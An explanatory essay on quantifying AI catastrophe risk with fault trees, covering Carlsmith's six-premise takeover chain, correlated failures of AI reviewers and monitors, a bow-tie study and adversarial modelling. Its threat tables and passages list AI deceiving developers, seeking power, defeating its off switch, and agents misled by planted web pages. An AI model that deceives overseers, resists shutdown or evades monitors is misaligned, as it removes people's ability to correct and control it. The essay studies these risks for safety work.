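Nobody has measured these effects in safety work, and the result depends on how good the AI is. By Siddique's formula, starting from the draft does no harm once the AI finds about 84% of the hazards by itself. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't fit its formula.) But the car experiment is evidence for part of the argument, because an incomplete AI draft is a pruned tree. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems and still gave too little weight to what the diagram left out.

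The order of work is easy to change. Shentu and Trapp (2025) built an assistant that suggests further causes for a fault tree a person has already drawn, and tried it on a system that keeps a car in its lane. The email company could do the same. Its engineers could draw the data-leak tree before seeing any draft, then ask an AI what they missed. Siddique calls for controlled studies that compare the two orders. Researchers could begin with the tree for a car that won't start, since they already know how many problems people overlook when half its branches are missing.

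## Does splitting a scenario into steps distort its probability?

An analyst could put every route to a catastrophe on a tree and still get the total wrong, because people may judge a chain of steps differently from the event as a whole. Much of the argument about this concerns Carlsmith's (2021) estimate of the risk from loss of control. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke an AI takeover into six premises and multiplied their probabilities.

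### Six premises on one path

The premises concern "APS" systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would allow it to do. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the six premises form a single path through an event tree.

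| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
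| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and warns readers not to rely on it. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Even certainty about the first two premises would raise the product only to 9.9%, so Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes outside the chain.

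The superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, answered the same questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. The product of their first three probabilities is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They differed most from Carlsmith on the fifth premise, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Someone who saw only the totals would probably assume that the superforecasters were less worried about every premise. The last premise is partly a question of values, on which a good forecasting record may not matter much.

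The superforecasters' own figure for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product in the table. The table multiplies the group's median answer to each question, and those medians may come from different people, so the product may not match any one person's belief. Twelve other reviewers of the report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Breaking the question into steps showed where these reviewers disagreed but did not make them agree.

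### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the time Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the forecast in 2016, Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have left him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win.

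Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy" and found three faults in it. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the success of earlier ones. They forget that an event can happen without some of the listed stages. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. One failed forecast, chosen because it failed, can't show how common these faults are, but each can make a chain's estimated probability wrong.

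The first fault can have a large effect even when every separate estimate is right. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies handle AI competently. If they do, each of four steps towards disaster has a 0.1 chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 0.9 chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. But the true chance of all four is

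0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

If the first step happens, that is evidence that people are handling AI badly, which makes the second step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90. An expert who has learned to distrust extreme answers might hesitate to give the last two.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He calculated that someone who stays near 50% on each step to sound reasonably uncertain will end up near 1.5% with six steps and near 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

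Carlsmith's report includes a version with three premises, which also comes to about 5%. That is weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith tried to keep the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. When Soares gave quick estimates for both lists, the three-step list came to 77% and the six-step list to 69%. That difference is much smaller than the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, so most of their disagreement is about AI.

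### Which outcome gets the chain?

A chain lowers the probability of whatever lies at the end of it. Suppose someone thinks a good outcome needs six things to go right and gives each an 80% chance, given the ones before. That leaves

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or a 26% chance of a good outcome and a 74% chance of a bad one. If the same person had listed six things that must go *wrong* and given each 80%, the chance of a bad outcome would be 26%. The person sounds equally confident both times, but the risk is almost three times as high in the first case.

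Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. The example in the comments has three: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares offers these figures as an illustration, not as personal estimates. Carlsmith's report also restates its argument in positive terms, but in that version humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails, so a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of survival.

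Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance. This is the forgotten-routes fault again, now on the side of survival. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the total would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46

which is twice the figure from the chain alone. Carlsmith's own chain is just as sensitive. A mere 5% chance of catastrophe in the worlds where one of the six premises fails would raise the total from 5.1% to about 9.9%.

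Splitting can also exaggerate a danger. Harms, another MIRI researcher, imagines someone who splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Multiplying those chances gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe even though each yearly figure sounds cautious. The mistake is to choose 99% for a year like 2093 without asking what the world would be like if humanity had survived every year before it.

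### Why people still use steps

Multiplying probabilities is appropriate when an event requires several things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In Carlsmith's view, the skill is in identifying the steps an argument has, and three is close to the minimum for an AI takeover: someone builds the AI, making it safe is hard, and people fail to do so. If one factor affects several steps, it should become a step itself. In the example about competence, the analyst would branch first on whether people handle AI competently, and could then safely use 0.9 or 0.1 for every later step, depending on the branch. Carlsmith doubts that every premise shares such a factor, since how soon AI arrives seems to have little to do with how hard it is to make safe.

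Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous" example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman also defended the method, noting that the probabilities were already conditional and that a search for other routes had found none nearly as likely. But a reader pointed out that conditioning is hard in practice. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly every later step more likely. Another person recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into steps all the time. That is only a recollection, but it counts against treating the method itself as a fallacy.

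Judging the whole event at once can also distort its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that a detailed story can seem more likely than one of its parts. "An AI steals money, rents computers and copies itself onto them" may sound more convincing than "an AI copies itself onto other computers", because the story supplies a reason. But every case of the first is also a case of the second, so the first can't be more likely. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities makes this mistake much harder to make.

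### Adding routes with an OR gate

A fault tree has an obvious remedy for forgotten routes, which is to draw several chains and join them with an OR gate. A reply by Harms to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog shows how much this can matter. The blogger had split extinction or loss of control through misaligned AI into five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Harms objected that this leaves out misuse, among other routes. The blogger had in fact considered misuse separately and given it 8%, three times as much as the whole chain. If the two routes are independent, an OR gate gives

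1 − (1 − 0.026) × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.10

Anyone who quoted the 2.6% as the risk from AI would be leaving out most of the risk that the blogger believed in.

Carlsmith's chain has gaps of this kind, though perhaps smaller ones. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or someone might accidentally release one that nobody would have chosen to use. Carlsmith doubts that such routes make up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, adding them would less than double the chain's estimate. Barrett and Baum's six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe also form a single chain, so they would need the same treatment.

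An OR gate does nothing about poor conditioning within each chain, and it creates a new opportunity for error. Six independent routes at a modest-sounding 10% each add up to

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

so a cautious reluctance to go below 10% can make a catastrophe look almost as likely as not.

Psychologists have found that people generally give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the ways it could happen, and a lower one when it spells out the alternatives. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. For example, people rate "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" as more likely than "homicide", although the two cover the same deaths. The students and mechanics who overlooked the missing branches of a car's fault tree made a similar mistake.

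Listing specific examples does not always raise the estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. People may picture typical cases when they hear a general description, but judge the unusual examples instead when those are listed. It is hard to say which result applies to AI catastrophes, because nobody knows what a typical one would be. An analyst who adds unusual routes to a tree can't assume that the experts' estimates will rise, or that any rise comes from better thinking.

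### A map of the doom debate

A chain has one path to catastrophe and treats every exit from it as safe. A fully branched tree gives each exit its own chance of catastrophe. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, published such a tree in May 2026 as a website where people can enter their own probabilities. Every branching follows the same rule:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

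where E is the catastrophe and A is one kind of world, such as one in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely. The tree has four branchings and ends in five kinds of world. With invented probabilities, it might look like this:

| Kind of world | Chance of this world | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
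| The danger comes from several AIs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| One AI, with no internal model of the catastrophe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| One AI that has such a model but doesn't expect the catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| One AI that expects the catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.085 |

The total is an average of the chances in the third column, weighted by how likely each world is, so adding branches doesn't push it towards zero. The website's reset button sets every value to 50%, which makes the total 50% as well, whereas Carlsmith's chain would give 1.6% with every premise at 50%. The total is still meaningless, though, if someone answers 50% without believing it.

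The site also compares two people's trees by copying one answer at a time from one to the other and recording how far the total moves. In the example above, raising the answer on the danger from several AIs from 10% to 15% would add 1.5 percentage points to the total. They can use this to find the disagreement most worth discussing. While drawing the tree, its makers also noticed a danger they had hardly considered, that a powerful and well-meaning AI might make a mistake.

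Readers objected to the choice of branches. Several saw little point in asking whether an AI has an internal model of the catastrophe. They wanted questions that mattered more to them, such as how quickly AI will improve, whether current safety techniques will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. These omissions are serious. The tree covers every possible world, but someone who thinks a treaty is the best hope has to account for it in all five probabilities of catastrophe, and the diagram doesn't show how. Carlsmith's chain is less complete but gives people more to debate.

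One member of the project came to doubt the exercise for another reason. *are we locked into p doom* argues that many of the team's draft branches depended on undefined words, such as "goal" and "dangerous", so their probabilities measured little more than intuition. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only 40% to artificial general intelligence by the same date, which suggests that definitions matter. The post proposes instead multiplying the chances that dangerous conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they worsen faster than people can correct them. This is also a chain of three steps, so it too tends to produce a low number.

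### Checking a chain

The simplest check is to estimate the probability of the whole event before breaking it down, then compare that estimate with the product of the step probabilities. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the two differed. The comparison is less informative if someone has tried to make the figures agree, as Carlsmith did. A mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong, since the direct estimate may rest on a vivid story, and the step probabilities may not properly assume that the earlier steps happened. But if the direct estimate is 10% and the product is 1%, the expert can go back through the steps and ask what the world would look like if all the earlier ones had happened. It also helps to give one group a short version of the chain and another group a long version.

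Estimating the opposite outcome is harder, but probably more useful. It requires a separate list of conditions that would be enough for things to go well, not just the reverse of each premise. Suppose an expert accepts Carlsmith's 5% for the chain to catastrophe and gives 26% to a six-step chain to safety. Together they cover only 31% of the possibilities. In the other 69%, at least one step of each chain fails, and the expert has not yet said what happens. If a tenth of those cases end in catastrophe, the total risk is about 12%, and if half do, it is about 40%. Refining the six premises would hardly affect that difference, so the expert should examine the uncovered cases first.

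## Do the safeguards on a tree fail together?

An AND gate can make a risk look tiny. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards fail only in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. The fault tree looks the same in both cases, with ten basic events under one gate, each with a probability of 0.1.

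When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that these typically make up a tenth of all failures, and that no number of spare units can bring the total risk below the risk from the shared cause.

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes two pressure sensors attached to the same tap on a pipe. Solids can plug the tap and disable both sensors, or somebody can calibrate both wrongly. The failures need not happen at once. Damp air may ruin the gas detectors in a room weeks apart, but if nobody tests them in the meantime, none will be working when gas leaks. To find such causes, analysts look for whatever the safeguards have in common, such as their design, software, location or maintenance staff. For AI safeguards, the list would include the underlying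 model and its training data.

### One model behind two safeguards

Suppose the company in the data-leak example rebuilds its permission check around a language model and replaces the human reviewer with the same model. In separate tests, the check misses 10% of harmful actions and the AI reviewer misses 20%. The tree already uses these figures, so the chance of a leak seems to stay at 0.0011 a month.

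But the reviewer sees only what the check has let through, and wording that fools the model once will often fool it again. If the AI reviewer misses 60% of those actions, the chance of a leak is

0.03 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.0005 = 0.0023

which is about twice as high. The log file's share of the risk falls from 45% to 22%, so the company's priorities should change too.

The reviewer's test result was correct. The reviewer would miss only about 16% of the harmful actions that the check stops, which brings its average miss rate over all harmful actions down to 20%.

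### The beta-factor model

Engineers often can't list every shared cause, so they estimate how much all of them contribute together. The most common method is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For two similar safeguards that each fail with probability Q,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. With fully independent failures it would be 1%. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind lowers the 2.6% only to about 2.1%, whereas three independent safeguards would all fail together 0.1% of the time.

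Shared causes raise the joint failure rate by a larger factor when individual failures are rare. If two valves each fail once in a thousand times and 10% of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 10%), both fail together about once in 10,000 times, which is about a hundred times as often as independent valves would. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, both would miss 1% of attacks if they were independent and can miss at most 10%, so shared causes can raise the rate no more than tenfold. The absolute risk is still much higher than for the valves.

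Analysts can estimate β from failure records or expert judgment. Rausand also describes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions in an international safety standard, IEC 61508, on matters such as physical separation and staff training. The checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. It was designed for industrial equipment, and two copies of one language model probably have much more in common than two sensors do.

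The model has other limits. It assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard in the group, so it can't represent a cause that disables only two out of three. It can also understate the benefit of an improvement. Suppose the company removes half the shared failures in the example. An analyst who lowers β from 0.2 to 0.1 but leaves Q at 0.1 is treating the removed failures as independent ones, and gets a 1.8% chance that both safeguards fail. If those failures no longer happen, the chance is 0.01 + 0.08², or about 1.6%.

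### A narrow interval for loss of control

A bow-tie study from June 2026 shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. It estimated a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. On the left of its bow-tie are six threats, each with two or three barriers. The most likely value of each input appears in brackets here:

| Threat (chance by 2070) | Barriers (chance that each fails) | Contribution |
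|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself (0.15) | Containment (0.6), limits on computing power (0.4), alignment methods (0.45) | 0.0162 |
| AI that seeks power (0.18) | Adversarial testing (0.5), international governance (0.55), limits on computing power (0.4) | 0.0198 |
| AI that deceives its developers (0.20) | Training to accept correction (0.6), inspection of the model's workings (0.5), alignment methods (0.45) | 0.0270 |
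| Bad values that become permanent (0.12) | Review of the AI's values (0.55), inspection of the model's workings (0.5), alignment methods (0.45) | 0.0148 |
| AI that defeats its off switch (0.14) | Hardware failsafe (0.65), spare off switches (0.6), limits on computing power (0.4) | 0.0218 |
| Malicious misuse (0.10) | Access control (0.45), international governance (0.55) | 0.0248 |
| Total | | 0.1244 |

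Each contribution is the chance of the threat multiplied by the chances that its barriers fail. The study gave every barrier a range of 0.1 on either side of its most likely value, and gave the threats ranges that together run from 0.05 to 0.30. It then drew values from these ranges 1,000 times. The median was a little above the table's total, mainly because some ranges extend further upward than downward.

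The study's interval is narrow mainly because the simulation drew all 23 input values independently, so high and low values roughly cancelled out in most runs. The study treats the narrow interval as a sign that its results are robust, but errors in the inputs are probably correlated, because most of them rely on the same few reports. If those reports are too pessimistic, many inputs are too high at once. The study also doesn't always use the reports carefully. It cites Carlsmith for a figure of about 65% on AI systems resisting shutdown, but Carlsmith's two 65% premises are about whether people can build such systems and whether the systems do great damage.

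The study's sensitivity test gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The total is 8.2% with all six threats at the bottom of their ranges and 17.9% with all six at the top. That range is three times as wide as the published interval, even though the test holds the barriers fixed. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the 90% interval would be roughly 6% to 23%. That is the opposite extreme, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between.

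Some barriers appear more than once. Alignment methods, for example, appear under three threats, and a single run could draw them as strong against one threat and weak against another. In the sensitivity test, moving all three together shifted the total from 11.5% to 14.1%, almost the width of the published interval. But using one draw for each repeated barrier would widen the interval by only about a fifth, so most of the problem comes from treating all the other inputs as independent.

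The 12.8% also depends on the barriers against each threat failing independently. If they do, the three barriers against a deceptive AI all fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.135. But an AI that is good enough at deception might defeat all three at once, and the probability could then be as high as 0.45, the failure probability of the most reliable barrier. If the barriers against every threat failed together as often as the inputs allow, the total would be about 38%. The study warns that assuming independence may underestimate correlated failures, but its interval does not account for this.

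The study also misinterprets its severity score. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, which it describes as the harm once people have lost control, and concludes that other safeguards would usually keep the harm fairly low. But its formula multiplies each outcome's severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score also counts cases in which people keep control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six outcomes that can happen together. If the six outcomes are independent once people have lost control, the study's inputs imply an 85% chance that at least one happens. The mildest, a breakdown of society and the economy, has a severity of 7.

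### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. However, calculating the probability for an AND gate requires how often both models are wrong, which these figures don't measure.

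Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

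effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Some of the errors may have been reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the questions were ones on which people disagreed a lot.

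Failures on mathematics problems are less open to interpretation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 such problems, and all 67 models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Because there were so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

How much a panel helps also depends on how the company combines its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company that blocks an email whenever any reviewer objects can catch a harmful email that only one model flags, which a majority vote would let through, but it would also block more harmless emails.

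Shared errors affect the probabilities on a tree as well as the safeguards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three leading companies' models to forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. SaferAI's five simulated experts all came from one model, and these results suggest using models from several companies would have helped only a little.

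None of these tests involved safeguards watching an AI agent, so their figures shouldn't be used in the data-leak tree. But given their results, anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two AI reviewers should have to show that the reviewers fail independently.

Methods for making AI systems safe can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. The same five conditions could defeat all three:

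- AI abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- The model learns to deceive early in its training.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Other combinations share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal workings directly. According to Dung and Mai's table, only the last of the five conditions could clearly make both fail.

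The table is a useful start, but it shows only which conditions could defeat a technique, not how likely those conditions are. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it isn't always consistent. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception, but according to the text, systems trained with it may be prone to deception.

### Adding the shared cause to the tree

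The simplest remedy is to make the shared cause a basic event, as with the login outage that could prevent both detection and stopping. Suppose the language model never recognises about 5% of harmful actions, all of a certain kind, and the two safeguards fail independently on the rest. That would be enough to explain why the AI reviewer misses 60% of what the check lets through. The new basic event would be "the model can't recognise this kind of action", or in a Bayesian network, a node with an arrow to each safeguard. Including the cause shows the company what to fix, but the analyst has to identify it first.

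A copula can represent dependence without naming a cause. It is a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions into one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using copulas for chains of work in which AI does some of the steps, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. By a result called Sklar's theorem,

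F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where F is the joint distribution, F₁ to Fₙ are the distributions of the separate quantities, and C is the copula, which describes how they vary together. An analyst could therefore keep all 23 ranges in the bow-tie study and change only the copula. Moving from independent inputs to inputs that rise and fall in step is what widens the interval to roughly 6% to 23%.

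Choosing the right copula is hard. Chen measured the correlation between every pair of the 67 models and fitted a Gaussian copula, the best-known kind. It predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. Another copula, which gives more weight to joint failures, predicted 2.6%.

Part of the difficulty is that knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together doesn't determine how often a larger group does. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, exactly as if they were independent. All three could still fail together a quarter of the time, or never.

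### Does using different models help?

Jones recommends reducing shared failures by using different technologies and manufacturers and by avoiding shared power, controls and locations. For AI reviewers, the obvious equivalent is to use models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

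P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families had 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation had again fallen.

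The formula helps explain this, because error rates matter as well as correlation. If the company's two safeguards had these correlations, the results would be:

| AI reviewer | Misses among all harmful actions | Correlation with the check | Chance of a leak per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the check | 20% | 0.36 | 0.0024 |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 0.0020 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 0.0018 |

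Here the more accurate reviewer is the better choice, even though it comes from the same family. A different kind of safeguard, such as a limit on how many records the agent can send, might work even better, because misleading wording can't get around it.

### How much dependence is worth modelling?

Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten pairs that might depend on each other, and ten inputs have 45. The 23 inputs in the bow-tie study have 253 pairs. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But they warn that modelling these dependencies can require so many uncertain new numbers that it defeats the purpose.

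A quicker approach is to calculate the two extremes first. If the company's check and AI reviewer fail independently, the chance of a leak is 0.0011 a month. If the reviewer misses everything the check misses, it is 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.0005 = 0.0035. A company that can tolerate 0.005 doesn't need to know more, but one that can tolerate only 0.002 needs to estimate how often the reviewer misses what the check misses.

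That company can measure what it needs directly, without estimating any correlations, by sending harmful test actions through both safeguards in order. Out of 200 actions, about 20 should get past the check. If the reviewer misses 12 of those, its measured miss rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A better first safeguard would let fewer actions through, so the company would need more tests to find out how often the second one misses them.

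## Do branch probabilities hold when attackers and defenders respond?

Attackers can read an estimate of where they are likely to strike, or look at the defences it led to, and strike somewhere else. A reactor pump, by contrast, fails at the same rate whether or not anybody has drawn a fault tree of the plant, and installing a spare doesn't make the old pump break down more often.

The data-leak tree contains both accidents and possible attacks. The agent misreads an instruction by accident, and a filter for web pages won't change how often that happens. But somebody may have written the misleading web page on purpose. In the tree, a filter that stops nine out of ten such pages lowers the monthly chance of a leak by 0.00018. That reduction disappears if the attackers switch to misleading emails that work as often.

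### A bank and an insurer

Suppose a criminal group can attack either a bank or an insurer, and values them equally. Attacks on the bank succeed 60% of the time and attacks on the insurer 50%. A government programme then protects the bank, which cuts the success rate there to 20%. These figures are invented. If an analyst gives each target a fixed 50% chance of being the one attacked, the chance that an attack succeeds is

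Before: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

After: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

A group that picks the easier target would have attacked the bank before the programme and will now attack the insurer. Its success rate falls only from 60% to 50%, so the tree makes the programme look twice as effective as it is.

The fixed tree also can't show how best to divide the protection. Suppose the programme can split its 40 percentage points between the two firms in any way. The tree gives 35% for every split, because a point off either target lowers the result equally. But if the group can choose its target, taking all 40 points off the bank leaves the group a 50% chance at the insurer, while taking 25 off the bank and 15 off the insurer leaves it a 35% chance at either.

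### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The best-known dispute over this problem began with a presidential directive of April 2004, which required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. DHS completed its first assessment in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents by risk with a method that it traced to studies of reactor safety.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review that DHS requested, describes the department's event tree model. The tree had 17 stages in chronological order, from how often a group starts an attack to how the authorities detect it. The analysts solved a separate tree for each biological agent, and the largest had 192,928 paths. Every branching was a chance event with a probability supplied by experts,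 even where it represented a decision by a terrorist or the government.

The review committee's main objection was that the tree fixed attackers' choices in advance. Even if a discovery had completely changed the estimated harm from one biological agent, the probability of terrorists choosing it would have stayed the same. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also expected that any real attack would change all the probabilities in the tree, so analysts would have to start again. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council chapter that proposes alternatives, states that event trees alone are insufficient for terrorism.

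Another complaint was that DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total. If better detection had cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the published figures would not have changed. The committee also found that the formula for the average number of repeat attacks was wrong. For terrorists with a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it gave 1.25 attacks instead of 10. DHS admitted the error but replied that it did not affect results reported as shares. That seems to be true, but it also shows that reporting only shares can hide large errors.

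The committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report. In its final report, it told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

### Making the attacker's move a decision

Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, proposed replacing the event tree with a decision tree. At each decision node, the attacker chooses the branch with the highest expected damage. Events the attacker doesn't control, such as whether the authorities intercept a shipment, keep their probabilities. The analyst solves the tree from the end backward, because the best early choice depends on the choices and events that follow.

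Another model in the review includes the defender's decisions too:

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − reduction(d, a, m)]

Here d is the defender's investment, a is the attack and m is the defender's response afterwards. The defender invests first, on a scale too large to hide, so the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack that remains. The defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment paid for. In the example of the bank and the insurer, a defender using this method would choose the division that leaves both at 35%.

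Parnell and two colleagues at West Point compared a model of this kind with standard probabilistic risk assessment. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) quotes Parnell's conclusion that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. An invented example shows how both can happen:

| Threat | Chance that the attacker picks it | Damage if picked | Risk on a fixed tree |
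|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Y | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 18 |

In the fixed tree, X ranks first and Z last. An attacker who wants to do the most damage picks Z, which reverses the order and raises the expected damage from 18 to 50. If the defender then makes Z impossible, the attacker switches to Y and the expected damage falls to 30.

Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, also argue from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They write that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and planes as the weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker because any one detailed plot is unlikely in advance, and a tree that covers many plots adds their probabilities together. The total is too low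 only if the experts' probabilities are wrong or the tree leaves plots out.

### The department's reply

In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied ignoring that attackers are intelligent. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions, and had evidence of what terrorists do. It also said that one committee member had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could account for an adversary's reasoning in this way.

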